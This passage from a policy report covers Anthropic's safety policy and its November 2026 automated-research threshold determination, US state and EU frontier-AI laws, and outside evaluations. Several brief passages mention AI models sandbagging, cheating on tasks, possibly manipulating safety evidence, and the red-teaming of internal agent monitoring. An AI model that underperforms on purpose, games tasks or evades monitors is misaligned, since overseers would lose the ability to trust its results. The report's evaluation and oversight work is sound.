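- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match their overall standard, and delay if it has to.
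- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two situations require Anthropic to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Since a delay depends on clear or strong evidence, Anthropic is generally free to continue when it is uncertain about its competitors.

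### The roadmap of public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to reach them. The public goals are meant to make it harder for teams with commercial deadlines to postpone safety work.

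By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched a set of "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Meeting these goals doesn't show much about safety yet, since one was to start work and the other was to write a report.

A third goal was a better test of the roadmap. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that had run from April to September, and completed the goal on 6 October. So the roadmap can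 lead Anthropic to finish difficult work ahead of schedule, but Anthropic itself chose the target, ran the comparison and declared the result.

The October edition of the roadmap also added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The reasoning was that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research itself moves too fast.

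### Who decides, and who can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development and release go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

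The Trust has more power over the board than over the release of any single model. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public, says that the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The Trust could replace directors who approved a reckless policy, but probably not in time to stop a particular release.

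Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The policy requires no notice period and no outsider's consent. None of the other four companies' frameworks gives an outsider a veto over changes either. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, even though readers could easily get the impression that it could not.

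Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The July version narrowed access to the unredacted report inside the company. Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. Three of the four revisions after February also reworded a threshold, in two cases the one for automated research.

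### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because faster progress in AI could bring every other danger sooner. If models halve the time to the next generation, developers and governments have half the time to prepare safeguards for it.

Until February 2026 the policy had two levels for this risk. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level, along with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a misaligned model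 to an acceptable level. Anthropic therefore removed the threshold just as it was finding it difficult to show that its models were below it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding the duty, and it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

A model meets the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate, also meets the threshold.

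Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year, while better methods make each unit of compute go 3 times as far. The combined gain, or effective scale-up, is

3 × 3 = 9.

Two normal years would multiply the effective scale by 9 twice, so a year at double the rate brings

9 × 9 = 81.

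Doubling the rate squares the yearly factor because growth compounds, so an 18-fold scale-up would be far from enough. In this example, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at the normal rate and every 1.9 months at double the rate.

Anthropic also stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Suppose AI tools made better methods arrive twice as fast, while compute still grew threefold. Methods would then contribute a factor of 9 instead of 3, and the year's total would be 3 × 9 = 27, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, or two years of normal progress, without extra compute, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times as fast as normal. A company could therefore get a great deal of help from AI and still be below the threshold.

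Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, since more staff or compute could also speed up progress. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

These conditions left a case unclear until July 2026, when Anthropic specified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools keep it steady, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold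 meant to detect runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could become responsible for half of the company's progress without crossing the threshold, even though humans would probably find that research harder to oversee.

The highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's 2025 framework was much harder to reach. One way to reach it was to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. But OpenAI also had a lower threshold, for models that helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has not had such a lower threshold since February, though it writes that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

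### The November 2026 determination

As late as 1 September, Anthropic reported that the effect of Mythos 5.1 on the speed of its research was in line with current trends. Its position then changed over a few weeks, mostly in the documents for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. By 2 November, it had added that this had already occurred, and the amended prospectus said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

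On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator that had tested the model in September, also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

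As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless rejected the verdict on the model, citing METR's estimate that AI research inside Anthropic was already going about 1.9 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

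Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them will add safeguards late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or give a date, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. He also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow Anthropic's safety policy had to learn of the determination from a document for investors.

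### Duties and discretion after the threshold

Anthropic's plan for this threshold has five parts. The company will:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
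- become better than its bug bounty participants at finding ways past its own safeguards, which it says it achieved in October;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

Much of this work was already on the roadmap, so the determination added less new work than readers might expect from the word "threshold". Anthropic can also revise the roadmap's goals.

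External review is the most concrete of these duties, but it may not apply yet. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column with its own plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. The detailed rule requires a full outside review when the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it had not concluded that any current model had crossed it. On a strict reading, the duty would begin only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion about a model. The Trust can request a review before then, and Anthropic can always choose to have one. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the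 implications and would publish more.

The stricter standard remains a recommendation. Under it, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither malicious insiders nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Its controls on insiders should bind everyone up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and allow for the possibility that a model has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own, and the threshold does not by itself require the company to slow down. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so the promise could apply here, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

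At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down, although its policy did not require it to at this threshold. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety work. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic can reverse both steps without breaking its policy. The company's chief executive wants the law to limit that freedom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

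## What state and European law makes binding

Developers can still rewrite their safety frameworks, but the largest ones can no longer ignore them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, regardless of their own policies. As of December 2026, only the California and EU laws are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require a framework until a year later.

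The state laws mostly require a developer to set thresholds and keep to them, but don't specify where the thresholds must lie. A company has to provide the safeguards it promises, so one that promises less has fewer obligations. In the EU, a regulator can in principle reject the level of risk that a company has chosen.

### Which developers the laws cover

The three states use almost the same definitions. The enacted California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

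A start-up with a huge training run but few sales is therefore exempt from most of the requirements. It still has to publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the states have few ways to enforce these duties.

The EU has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall under the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" but under none of the state laws. Systemic risk here means risk from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would qualify. In a statement published with the text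 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The state laws could have the opposite problem and miss capable models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model after four years with an eighth of the compute. The new model would fall outside all three state laws but still within the EU's.

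The European Commission can change its threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of the California law would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
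|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) |
| Revenue test for most duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| What the developer must publish | Framework; a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings | Training data summary; most safety documents go to the regulator |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signed the Code; all must assess and reduce risks |
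| False statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance | Same | Same | Fines for inaccurate answers to the regulator's requests |
| Who can bring a case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
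| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), but it is unclear when some of its duties begin. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies only to the framework and the audit, so the rules on transparency reports and false statements seem to start in 2027. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists transparency reports among the duties that begin in 2028. In the EU, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the recent AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the AI Act but did not change the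 dates for these models.

### What the states require and punish

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines and tests its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside assessors played. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

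None of these duties limits how dangerous a model may be. The figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries determines which risks a framework must address, not how much of that risk a company may create. One company could set its biological threshold at a model that helps a novice, another could set it at a model that designs a pandemic without human help, and both could satisfy the law.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than that of California and Illinois. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while the other two states require only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A New York court might therefore find a vague framework inadequate, but a detailed account of weak safeguards would probably pass.

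The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The governor signed it in December 2025 but negotiated changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment replaced the whole text, and the new text contains neither requirement. The amendment also lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

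New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the state could demand more information without passing a new law. New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence without a safety test, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

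The rule on false statements applies to more than the required documents. A large developer could break it in a blog post or an interview, for example by claiming to have completed a test its framework requires when it had not. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption will probably cover a company that sincerely reads an ambiguous test result as reassuring, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

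Only a state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. Users, rivals and people harmed by a model cannot sue under any of the three laws for a breach of the framework duties, though employees in California can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The laws don't define what counts as a single violation, so a court might add several penalties together.

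In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### How the EU's Code of Practice defines acceptable risk

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers a detailed way of meeting these duties. For the main risks, a developer that has signed the Code goes through four steps:

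1. It defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so there is always a next one to watch for.
2. It explains why its use of the tiers will keep the risk acceptable and which safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and allows a safety margin. The margin has to account for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers might get around.
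4. It continues with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. Companies choose the level themselves but have to define it in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. CSET concludes that they cannot adjust their tolerance flexibly before a release. That is a little optimistic, since the Code allows a company to update its framework, including the tiers. But a company that does so must record how and why it changed the framework, keep it at least at the state of the art, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

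The AI Office also receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must give a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable, state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. California requires only a summary of the assessments and results, so the EU's regulator has much more material for challenging a company's reasoning.

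The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether they sign or not. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, while developers that don't sign have to show it by other means. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

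Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to this report. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

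### A framework weakened before a release

Suppose it is March 2028, and all four regimes apply in their current form. Larch's developer, which now has $20 billion in revenue and has signed the EU's Code, is about to release a successor to Larch. The new model is past the threshold for biological weapons, so the company's framework requires outside experts to spend ten weeks attacking the filter before release. They have spent three weeks, and a rival is about to launch. On 1 March the company changes "ten weeks" to "an appropriate period" in the framework, and the next day it releases the model.

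California could do little about the change itself, because the company has to comply with its framework and the new version permits the release. The company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so pointing out that competitors test for less time might be enough. The company might try to publish the change on 31 March, four weeks after the release. California's Attorney General could argue that the old version was still binding because it was the one on the website. The law doesn't specify whether a change takes effect before it is published, and that question would probably decide the case.

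New York would have a slightly stronger case, because "an appropriate period" is hardly a detailed description. The company could fix that by writing "three weeks" instead, but the safeguard would be just as weak. Illinois adds an independent audit, which could reveal when the company actually made the change. But the auditor would have no breach to report if the company followed the new text and published it by the deadline.

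Under the EU's Code, the weaker safeguard could itself be a breach. The company has to show that the filter is robust enough against attack, with a margin for attackers who get past it. The AI Office could find that three weeks of testing doesn't show this, however clearly the company had announced the change. The Code also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on sale. If this applies to updates too, a change made the day before would be too late. If the company had not signed the Code, the AI Office could still judge its safeguards against the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk.

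If the company instead leaves the ten-week rule in place but releases the model after three weeks, it has broken its own framework, and all three states can fine it. If it also claims that the experts had their ten weeks, it has made a false statement. If the courts treated these as two separate violations, the maximum fine would be $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two states. The total of $10 million is 0.05% of the company's revenue.

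The state laws in effect let a company withdraw its promises openly but not break them quietly. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law required the company to keep it. The laws may also discourage firm promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise of "ten weeks" but probably not one of "an appropriate period". New York's requirement for detail is the only state provision that directly counters this incentive.

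### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of the state laws see this freedom as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Reason Foundation similarly argues that, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, a narrow law like SB 53 leaves room for experiment while its disclosures give legislators the information they need to write better rules later.

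The virology test described earlier supports part of this argument. If a legislature had written either company's pass line into law, by 2026 the limit would no longer have distinguished between leading models.

A disclosure law can also make a difference without setting a standard. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which makes competition fairer. A developer can no longer save money by going without a framework. Employees, customers and journalists can also compare successive versions of a framework and object when a promise disappears, but this depends on somebody reading them. The Reason Foundation worries that the confidential summaries of internal risks, which companies normally send to the state every three months, could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn.

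Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 a good first step for transparency but inadequate as a model for federal law. It objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that the law sets no minimum for what they must promise. A company could in effect write in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the company later found a serious risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk unless its own framework required it to. The group adds that Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

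Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles and reaches a similar verdict. It rates the law partial on three, vague on five and absent on two, and concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". The ratings partly reflect the choice of principles, since the two rated absent concern training data and explaining how a model works, and SB 53 was never mainly about either. The low marks for safety and accountability are more relevant, because they reflect that the law neither bans dangerous releases nor requires audits.

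The case for flexibility is stronger against fixed technical limits than against a general duty to keep risk acceptable, because a legislature can impose that duty without choosing a test or a number. This is roughly the EU's approach, in which developers set the tiers and can revise them but have to persuade a regulator that the result is safe enough. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have worked similarly.

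Companies can't be sure what a general duty requires until a regulator or a court has decided some cases, and the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter thought the AI Office had far too few skilled people and called for 100 staff in its safety unit. A regulator without enough expertise might accept whatever a company submits, and the EU's system would then offer little more protection than California's.

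Both sides now largely accept that developers should publish frameworks and follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this among US states and other governments, and identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The two sides mostly disagree about what else the law should require. Illinois will require independent verification, one of the critics' main demands, starting in 2028. None of the three states has adopted a minimum safety standard.

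## How outside evaluations are done and what they have found

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. For now, most outside scrutiny of frontier models happens on terms the developer has agreed to. This scrutiny, usually called auditing, covers four activities: testing a model, reviewing the developer's analysis of its risks, checking whether the company followed its own procedures, and working inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Each needs different access, and a company can do well in one while failing another.

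### Testing a model

An outside tester needs access to the model, preferably before release, and enough time and computing power to bring out its full ability. It also helps to have a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and to see the model's written reasoning. The tester can then find out what the model can do on a particular set of tasks, but can't prove that the model lacks an ability. These tests also don't show how the company uses the model internally or whether the safeguards described in its documents are running.

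Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days with the model to judge how well it could do AI research. METR gave it a small number of tasks, including open-ended research with a written report and a restricted version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

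An evaluator that depends heavily on the developer needs a way to tell whether its results are misleading. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI system read the model's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. Both checks have weaknesses, because a model may not write down everything that influences it and METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust.

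### Reviewing a risk analysis

A reviewer of a developer's risk analysis checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer needs the unredacted report and preferably the data behind it. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but may not notice that a number is wrong or that the developer left out an unfavorable result.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports since 2025. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

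A review two months later was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model, which METR thought was too small and coarse to provide much evidence. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

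METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if the report had been its only evidence. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any of them. A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, and a headline that mentions only the agreement omits the criticism, which is more useful. METR published its reviews of the original report and a corrected version together, so readers could see what Anthropic had changed.

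The report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR said in its updated review that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### Checking compliance with procedures

A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The auditor examines logs, records of decisions and system settings, and interviews staff, but may not need to use the model at all. The audit does not assess whether the promises were strong enough.

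Anthropic promises to commission this kind of check about once a year. The check covers the "main procedural commitments" in the company's policy and explicitly excludes outcomes.

A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows what such a check could add. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the public product would not have revealed the gap, because the filters worked there, and neither would reviewing a risk report that described the filters. An auditor could have found the gap within days by comparing the list of all traffic with the list of filtered traffic, but would have missed it by only checking whether Anthropic had published its reports on time.

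Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the most urgent need. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather outsiders investigate the open questions themselves and publish the evidence. Her argument applies more to claims about overall risk than to claims about filters, because whether a filter ran is a yes-or-no question.

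### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator can combine the other three activities. With a desk, a company laptop and access to internal tools, the evaluator can look up a log, ask the engineer who wrote it what it means, and follow up on things no outsider would have known to ask about. The main question is whether the company understands its own risks accurately. Embedded evaluators can't see what the company withholds, can't publish everything they see and, under the current voluntary arrangements, have no power to stop anything.

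Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto publication of the risk analysis as a whole, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

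OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments by four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR had already reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

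### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a frontier developer so far. METR used data and interviews, rather than model tests, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and on compute used in each area, staff numbers, data on AI use, its own analyses of the speed-up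 and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

The date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff was particularly useful data. A model can help with research for months before its release, and some models are never released. Outsiders who date progress by product launches will therefore notice an acceleration late.

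#### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

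| Analysis | Speed after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The lower and higher figures in the second row come from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

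Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work. AP (2026) left out this qualification, reporting only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the main cause. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight.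 A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run, and the idea may not work.

Taken literally, METR's central figures mean that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, since AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 2. AI would then have multiplied the speed of progress by

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

This matters for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which is roughly double the progress the company would expect without AI. On these numbers Anthropic would be slightly below the threshold, but by much less than the uncertainty in either number.

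#### Low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

Alongside the study, METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), using a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, meant to trigger preparation before the danger arrives.

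METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

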